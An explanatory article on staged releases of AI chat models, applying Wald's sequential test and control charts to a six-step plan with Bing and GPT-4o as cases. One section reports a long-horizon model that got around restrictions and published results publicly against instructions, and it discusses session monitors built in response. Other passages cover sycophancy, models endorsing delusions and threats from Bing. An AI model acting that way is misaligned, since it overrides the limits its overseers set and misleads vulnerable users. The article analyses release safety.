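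## How would a staged release with stopping rules work?

In a staged release, a lab gives a new model to growing shares of its users and decides at each step whether to continue, hold or go back. Each step produces new sessions, so the lab checks its failure count many times. An ordinary acceptance plan fixes the sample size beforehand and allows one decision at the end. A staged release needs a test whose error rates stay within their stated limits even if the lab checks the results every hour.

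### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed such a test during the Second World War. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, which quotes Wald's 1947 book at length, describes its origin. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing a fixed number of pairs, such as 1,000. Captain Garret L. Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was better, and that the remaining rounds were wasted. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald.

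Under Wald's rule, the tester makes one of three choices after every observation: accept, reject, or take another observation. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, names the acceptance and rejection of lots as the most common use. The tester chooses a good rate p₀, a bad rate p₁ and the two risks of error. After n sessions with k severe failures, the likelihood ratio is

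L = [p₁ᵏ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [p₀ᵏ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The sequential probability ratio test uses a ratio, L, which is the probability of the results if the model is bad divided by their probability if it is good. The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a good model, and the consumer's risk, β, is the chance of accepting a bad one. The lab rejects the model once L reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it once L falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues testing.

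Suppose the good rate is 0.01%, the bad rate is 0.1% and both risks are 5%. The two thresholds are then 19 and 1/19, or +2.944 and −2.944 as natural logarithms. Each failure adds ln(0.001/0.0001) = 2.303 to the score, and each clean session subtracts 0.0009005. With no failures, the lab can accept the model after 2.944/0.0009005 ≈ 3,270 sessions. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 2,560 sessions.

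| Severe failures so far | Reject if they all fall within | Otherwise accept after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot reject | 3,270 sessions |
| 1 | cannot reject | 5,830 sessions |
| 2 | 1,850 sessions | 8,390 sessions |
| 3 | 4,400 sessions | 10,940 sessions |

The limits for acceptance and rejection are two parallel lines on a graph of failures against sessions. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), a guide from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, shows that allowing smaller risks of a wrong decision moves the lines apart, so the lab must test longer.

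A fixed plan with the same two rates and risks takes about 6,290 sessions and allows two failures. Wald's test takes about 4,170 sessions on average for a model at the good rate and 2,480 for one at the bad rate. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with equally small risks needs fewer observations on average at either of the two rates. Wald's thresholds are good approximations. In this example, the bad model passes about 5.1% of the time and the good one fails about 2% of the time.

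The test's main drawback is that it has no maximum length. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this is one reason medical researchers rarely adopted it, since a trial can continue for a long time when the true value lies between the two chosen values. If a model's failure rate is about 0.04%, roughly one test in eight is still undecided after 10,000 sessions. A lab can set a maximum and hold back any model that is still undecided at that point. This can't increase the consumer's risk, because it only turns some possible acceptances into rejections.

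### What goes wrong when a lab keeps checking an ordinary test

An ordinary test has a 5% risk of error if someone looks at the result once. Every further look is another chance for luck to produce the result that ends the test. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates the total risk for two equally good treatments that researchers compare repeatedly at the 5% level. It is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% if they never stop looking. (The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) gives 19% for five looks, which seems too high.)

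Online experiments have the same problem. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) show the dashboard of a test in which both groups of users had the same web page. The result still crossed the significance threshold at one point, and anyone who stopped there would have announced a difference. They found that with 10,000 observations, constant checking can more than double the risk of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a severely inflated false alarm rate in simulated surveys where the researchers checked after every ten respondents.

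A lab running a release test usually wants permission to go ahead, so repeated checking raises the consumer's risk. Suppose the lab ships the model as soon as the results would pass any of these ordinary tests at the 5% level: no failures in 2,995 sessions, one in about 4,740, two in 6,290 or three in 7,750. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass about 11% of the time.

Wald's thresholds avoid this because they apply to the whole history of the test. For a bad model, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever falls to 1/19 is at most 1 in 19, however often anyone looks. Johari and colleagues put a related method into a large A/B testing platform in January 2015. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Adobe's version, which has been used in thousands of experiments. A lab that watches approval ratings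 daily could use one of these methods.

### Control charts for drift after release

A model that passed can still get worse if the lab changes the system prompt, adds a feature or attracts different users. Factories watch for similar declines with control charts, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s. An inspector plots the failure rate in regular samples and investigates any point outside set limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. For an average failure rate p and samples of size n, these limits are p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).

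These limits work badly when failures are rare. If a lab expects 0.8 failures in a day's sample, the upper limit is about 3.5, so four failures trigger an investigation. A model that hasn't changed would set off this alarm about every 110 days. It is better to set the limit using exact probabilities. If the alarm required five failures, an unchanged model would set it off about once in two years.

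Hospitals often plot the gaps between rare events instead. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines* quote a project that charted the days between bloodstream infections from catheters, because this "g chart" detects changes in rare events better than a chart of proportions does. Walberg and Brustad (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, used the number of operations between serious infections at a group of Norwegian hospitals. A lab could plot the number of sessions between severe failures.

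If Wald's test kept running after release, a long good period would hide a later problem. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, warned that after a long stretch with few defects, a great deal of bad product can pass before a one-sided test of this kind reacts. In the example above, 100,000 sessions at the good rate would lower the score to about −67 on average. If the model then deteriorated to the bad rate, the lab would need about 50,000 more sessions to reject it, including around 50 severe failures.

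The cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care units in England and Wales, used such a chart so that a unit's past successes could not build up "credit" against later deaths.

No chart helps much when there are few sessions. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* considers a hospital with seven relevant patients and a normal failure rate of 1.25%. Even if the odds of failure double, 84% of samples of that size contain no failures. A chatbot with 10,000 sessions a week in a minor language has the same difficulty detecting a failure that occurs in 1 of 100,000 sessions.

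### A complete release plan

This plan is for an imaginary lab with 100 million weekly users†, who each have five sessions a week†. A dagger marks every assumed value. The other figures are calculated from those values or come from sources already discussed.

Before testing, the lab writes down its definitions and sets separate limits for critical and major failures. Critical failures, such as threats and confirmed delusions, have a final limit of 1 in 100,000 sessions†, and major failures have a limit of 1 in 1,000 sessions†. A model must meet both limits. The lab reports minor failures but sets no limit for them†.

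Each sequential test has error risks of 5%† and a good rate one tenth of the limit†. The lab assumes that its grading, including human review of flagged sessions, finds 80% of failures†, so it needs a quarter more sessions than it would with perfect grading. To keep the results close to independent, the lab includes only one randomly chosen session per user in each test.

| Step | People exposed | Limit for critical failures | Go ahead after | Stop if |
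|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline sessions with simulated users | none | 1 in 1,000 sessions† | 4,100 clean sessions | 2 failures within 2,300 |
| 2. Deployment simulation | none | 1 in 10,000 replies† | 130,000 clean replies | any failure |
| 3. Volunteers, for at least 2 weeks† | 100,000† | 1 in 10,000 sessions† | 41,000 clean sessions | 2 failures within 23,000 |
| 4. Random 2% of users†, for at least 2 weeks† | 2 million | 1 in 100,000 sessions† | 410,000 clean sessions | 2 failures within 230,000 |
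| 5. Random 20% of users†, for at least 2 weeks† | 20 million | 1 in 100,000 sensitive sessions† | 410,000 clean sensitive sessions | 2 failures within 230,000 |
| 6. Everyone | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 sessions† | – | 5 failures in a day's sample of 1 million† |

In steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, a failure that doesn't stop the test postpones acceptance, as in Wald's example. It adds about 3,200 sessions in step 1, 32,000 in step 3 and 320,000 in steps 4 and 5. The lab tests for major failures separately on the same sessions, using the counts from step 1. If a test is still undecided when the lab runs out of users, the lab holds the model.

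**Offline tests.** The lab first checks the model on every known severe failure from earlier models, red teaming and user complaints. Then it runs the sequential test with simulated users. Half of these sessions have more than 15 questions†, a harsher mix than ordinary use. The model has the same system prompt, memory and filters as the finished product.

**Deployment simulation.** The lab needs as many as 130,000 clean replies because the limit of 1 in 10,000 replies includes the margin of 3.5 for past forecasting errors. The simulation covers only single replies, so the lab still needs the long sessions in step 1.

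In the volunteer stage, users sign up knowing that the model is new and that reviewers may read their conversations. They probably differ from other users, so results from this stage can justify stopping the release but not extending it to everyone.

The lab releases the model to a random share of users and increases that share in steps, with a stricter limit on severe failures as more people use it. This way, the model can harm few people while the lab knows little about it. A model that fails in 1 of 10,000 sessions would cause about 7,100 severe failures a day with all users, but about 140 with 2% of them. The lab would probably find at least two of these failures in the first 25,000 sessions it grades.

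Step 5 is meant to protect the people most at risk. If 1% of sessions† concern self-harm, a break-up or a belief in being followed, 20% of users produce about a million of these sensitive sessions a week. Suppose a model fails in 1 of every million sessions overall, and all the failures occur in sensitive ones. It would pass step 4, but its failure rate in sensitive sessions would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit, and step 5 would almost certainly stop it.

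Once the model is released to everyone, the lab grades a million random sessions a day† and stops the release if it finds five critical failures in a day. If the failure rate is at the good rate, chance alone triggers a stop about once in two years. If it is at the limit, the chance of a stop is 90% each day. The lab also uses a cumulative sum chart to detect slower increases in the failure rate.

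The employee on duty for safety can halt the release alone, at any hour, without having to prove that the rule requires it. Restarting it takes a committee with no members from the product team. Clinical trials offer a model for such a committee. CONSORT 2025 recommends that an independent data monitoring committee review results as they accumulate. A tester who feels that something is wrong can also hold the model until the committee answers in writing.

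**Rollback.** The lab keeps the old model running and must be able to move everyone back to it within an hour†. If all users are on the new model and it has 1 severe failure per 10,000 sessions, a delay of an hour leads to about 300 more failures, and a delay of a day leads to 7,100. The lab rehearses the switch before step 3. A quick change to the system prompt can limit the damage in the meantime, but the new configuration has to go through the tests again. A retrained model also starts again at step 1, with new sessions and half the consumer's risk of the previous attempt.

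If a model meets every limit, the lab uses ratings to decide whether it is useful enough to replace the old one. High ratings can't make up for a failed limit.

Today's models might not pass step 2, which allows no critical replies. GPT-5.4 was forecast to produce 3.1 replies per 100,000 that reinforced delusions, mania or paranoia. If a lab counted all of these as critical, it would expect about four in step 2. The lab could then fix the model, restrict it or argue openly for a higher limit, but it should make that argument before running the next test.

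### The plan applied to Bing and GPT-4o

Microsoft's waitlist for Bing chat was already a staged release, but as far as its published accounts show, the company had not set a number of failures at which it would stop. Under this plan, it would have had two good chances to catch Bing's problems. Step 1 would have included Deepa Gupta's complaint from India as a known failure to test for, if someone had passed it on from the support forum. Step 1 also requires many sessions with more than 15 questions, the length at which Bing's problems appeared.

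Whether those sessions would have produced a threat depends on the simulated users. Microsoft wrote that it took a lot of prompting to get such responses, and a simulated user who politely asked 20 questions about holidays might never have got one. Step 2 would have contributed little, because Microsoft had no large chat service of its own with recent conversations to replay, only its trials of earlier models.

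The result of step 3 would have depended on how often conversations led to threats, a rate Microsoft never published. Suppose long conversations made up 1% of the total and 1 in 100 of them led to a threat†. The overall rate would have been 1 in 10,000, and the volunteers' sessions would have stopped the release 95% of the time, after an average of about 31,000 graded sessions. If only 1 in 10,000 long conversations had led to a threat†, the overall rate would have been 1 in a million and Bing would probably have passed steps 3 and 4, though journalists would still have found cases to write about.

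For GPT-4o, the written definitions matter most. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, and a grader with no category for flattery or for confirming users' delusions would have missed the problem at every step. With those categories, deployment simulation would have been the best chance to catch it. The public noticed the change within days, so a comparison of 130,000 replayed replies should have revealed it. However, the replay would have needed to include users' memories, which OpenAI thought made sycophancy worse in some cases.

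The testers who said the model "felt" off could have delayed its release under the halting rule, but someone would still have had to find a way to measure what felt wrong. The A/B test would not have caught the problem, since users liked the model, and a test for threats would not have caught it either.

The slower rollout would have limited the harm even if every test had missed the problem. OpenAI released the update to all users over two days and recognised the problem two days later. At 2% of its 500 million weekly users, the slower rollout would have reached about 10 million people by then. But OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem, because fewer people would have been complaining.

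It is unknown how often the update did something critical, such as endorsing a delusion, rather than paying empty compliments. The plan sets no limit for minor failures, so if nearly all of the sycophancy was minor, the model would have passed, and the lab would have had to rely on its own judgment to stop the release.

### How labs stage releases now

OpenAI already releases models in steps, with a small A/B test before the full rollout. It also runs a deployment simulation before giving a model to its own employees. In one simulation, it replayed 120,000 employee coding sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, and found the newer model more misaligned in most categories.

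OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the most detailed recent account of a halted stage. The company had given some employees monitored access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, where earlier models had given up. In one case it published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's tests before this stage had not revealed such behaviour.

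OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Sometimes each action had looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence was not. A grader that reads one message at a time can miss manipulation spread over many messages for the same reason.

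OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

This is good evidence that a limited stage can reveal failures that tests miss, and that a lab will sometimes stop. It is weaker evidence that the repaired model is safe, because OpenAI didn't say how many sessions or failures there were, and the replays covered situations it already knew about. OpenAI also didn't describe a rule set in advance for when to pause and resume, and instead decided both as it went along. That worked with employees as users and no launch date to meet, but a public release puts more pressure on whoever decides.

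### Objections to testing on users

Critics can fairly say that a staged release turns early users into test subjects, and that the random 2%, unlike the volunteers in step 3, never agreed to this. A lab can reply that any release exposes people to failures it doesn't know about, and that releasing to everyone at once exposes the most people. That is a good reason to release in stages, but it doesn't justify hiding the new model from users. The lab should tell users in steps 4 and 5 that they have a new model and let them switch back. OpenAI moved a little way in this direction after the GPT-4o episode, when it promised to announce even small updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

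Vulnerable users are a harder case. Leaving them out of the early steps protects them for a few weeks, but the lab then learns how the model responds to them only after everyone has it. The plan above includes them in small numbers from step 4. The lab could also invite adults who have been through a crisis to join the volunteers, with support available, as some medical trials do for patients. There is no good equivalent for children, who can't consent for themselves, so the lab may have to keep them on the old model until the end.

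The plan's most serious weakness is that it could miss harms that develop slowly. *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a social survey whose data arrive quickly but take a long time to analyse, so stopping early saves little. Here stopping early could also do damage, because the lab could collect the 410,000 clean sessions for step 4 in less than a day, while ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusion for weeks. The minimum of two weeks per step helps only partly. The lab could also leave 1% of users on the old model for six months† and compare how people in both groups are doing, for example through surveys about sleep, isolation and money. It could also have graders read a whole month of one user's sessions together. Either method might reveal harm long after the release, so the lab must still be able to return to the old model at that point.

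Users seldom report manipulation, so the lab counts failures in randomly chosen sessions and uses complaints only as extra leads. The count then depends on how many failures the grader detects. If the grader finds 20% of subtle manipulation instead of the assumed 80%, a test designed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 can only test for 1 in 25,000. Zhang and colleagues' grader found two of nine recurring problems in a batch of conversations, which suggests that a detection rate this low is realistic. The lab can plant known cases of manipulation among the real sessions to measure how many the grader finds, and raise the number of sessions accordingly.

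Having reviewers read flagged sessions reduces users' privacy. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions, a daily sample of a million gives reviewers 10,000 harmless conversations to read, many of them about people's health or marriages. A second automatic grader that removed 90% of these would leave 1,000, but it would also discard some real failures. For its deployment simulations, OpenAI removed identifying information automatically and published only totals. Both protections are sensible, and so is excluding people who don't agree to the use of their data. But those people may have the most sensitive conversations, so the lab would learn least about the sessions it is most worried about.

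Sequential testing reduces the conflict somewhat, because the lab can stop reading as soon as it has enough evidence. For a model at the good rate, step 4 takes about 520,000 sessions on average, compared with about 790,000 for a fixed test with the same risks. The permanent sample in step 6 is harder to justify. A lab could make it smaller, but would then take longer to notice a deterioration. With 100,000 sessions a day instead of a million, collecting the same evidence would take ten times as long, and each extra day at the limit would mean about 700 more severe failures among all users.
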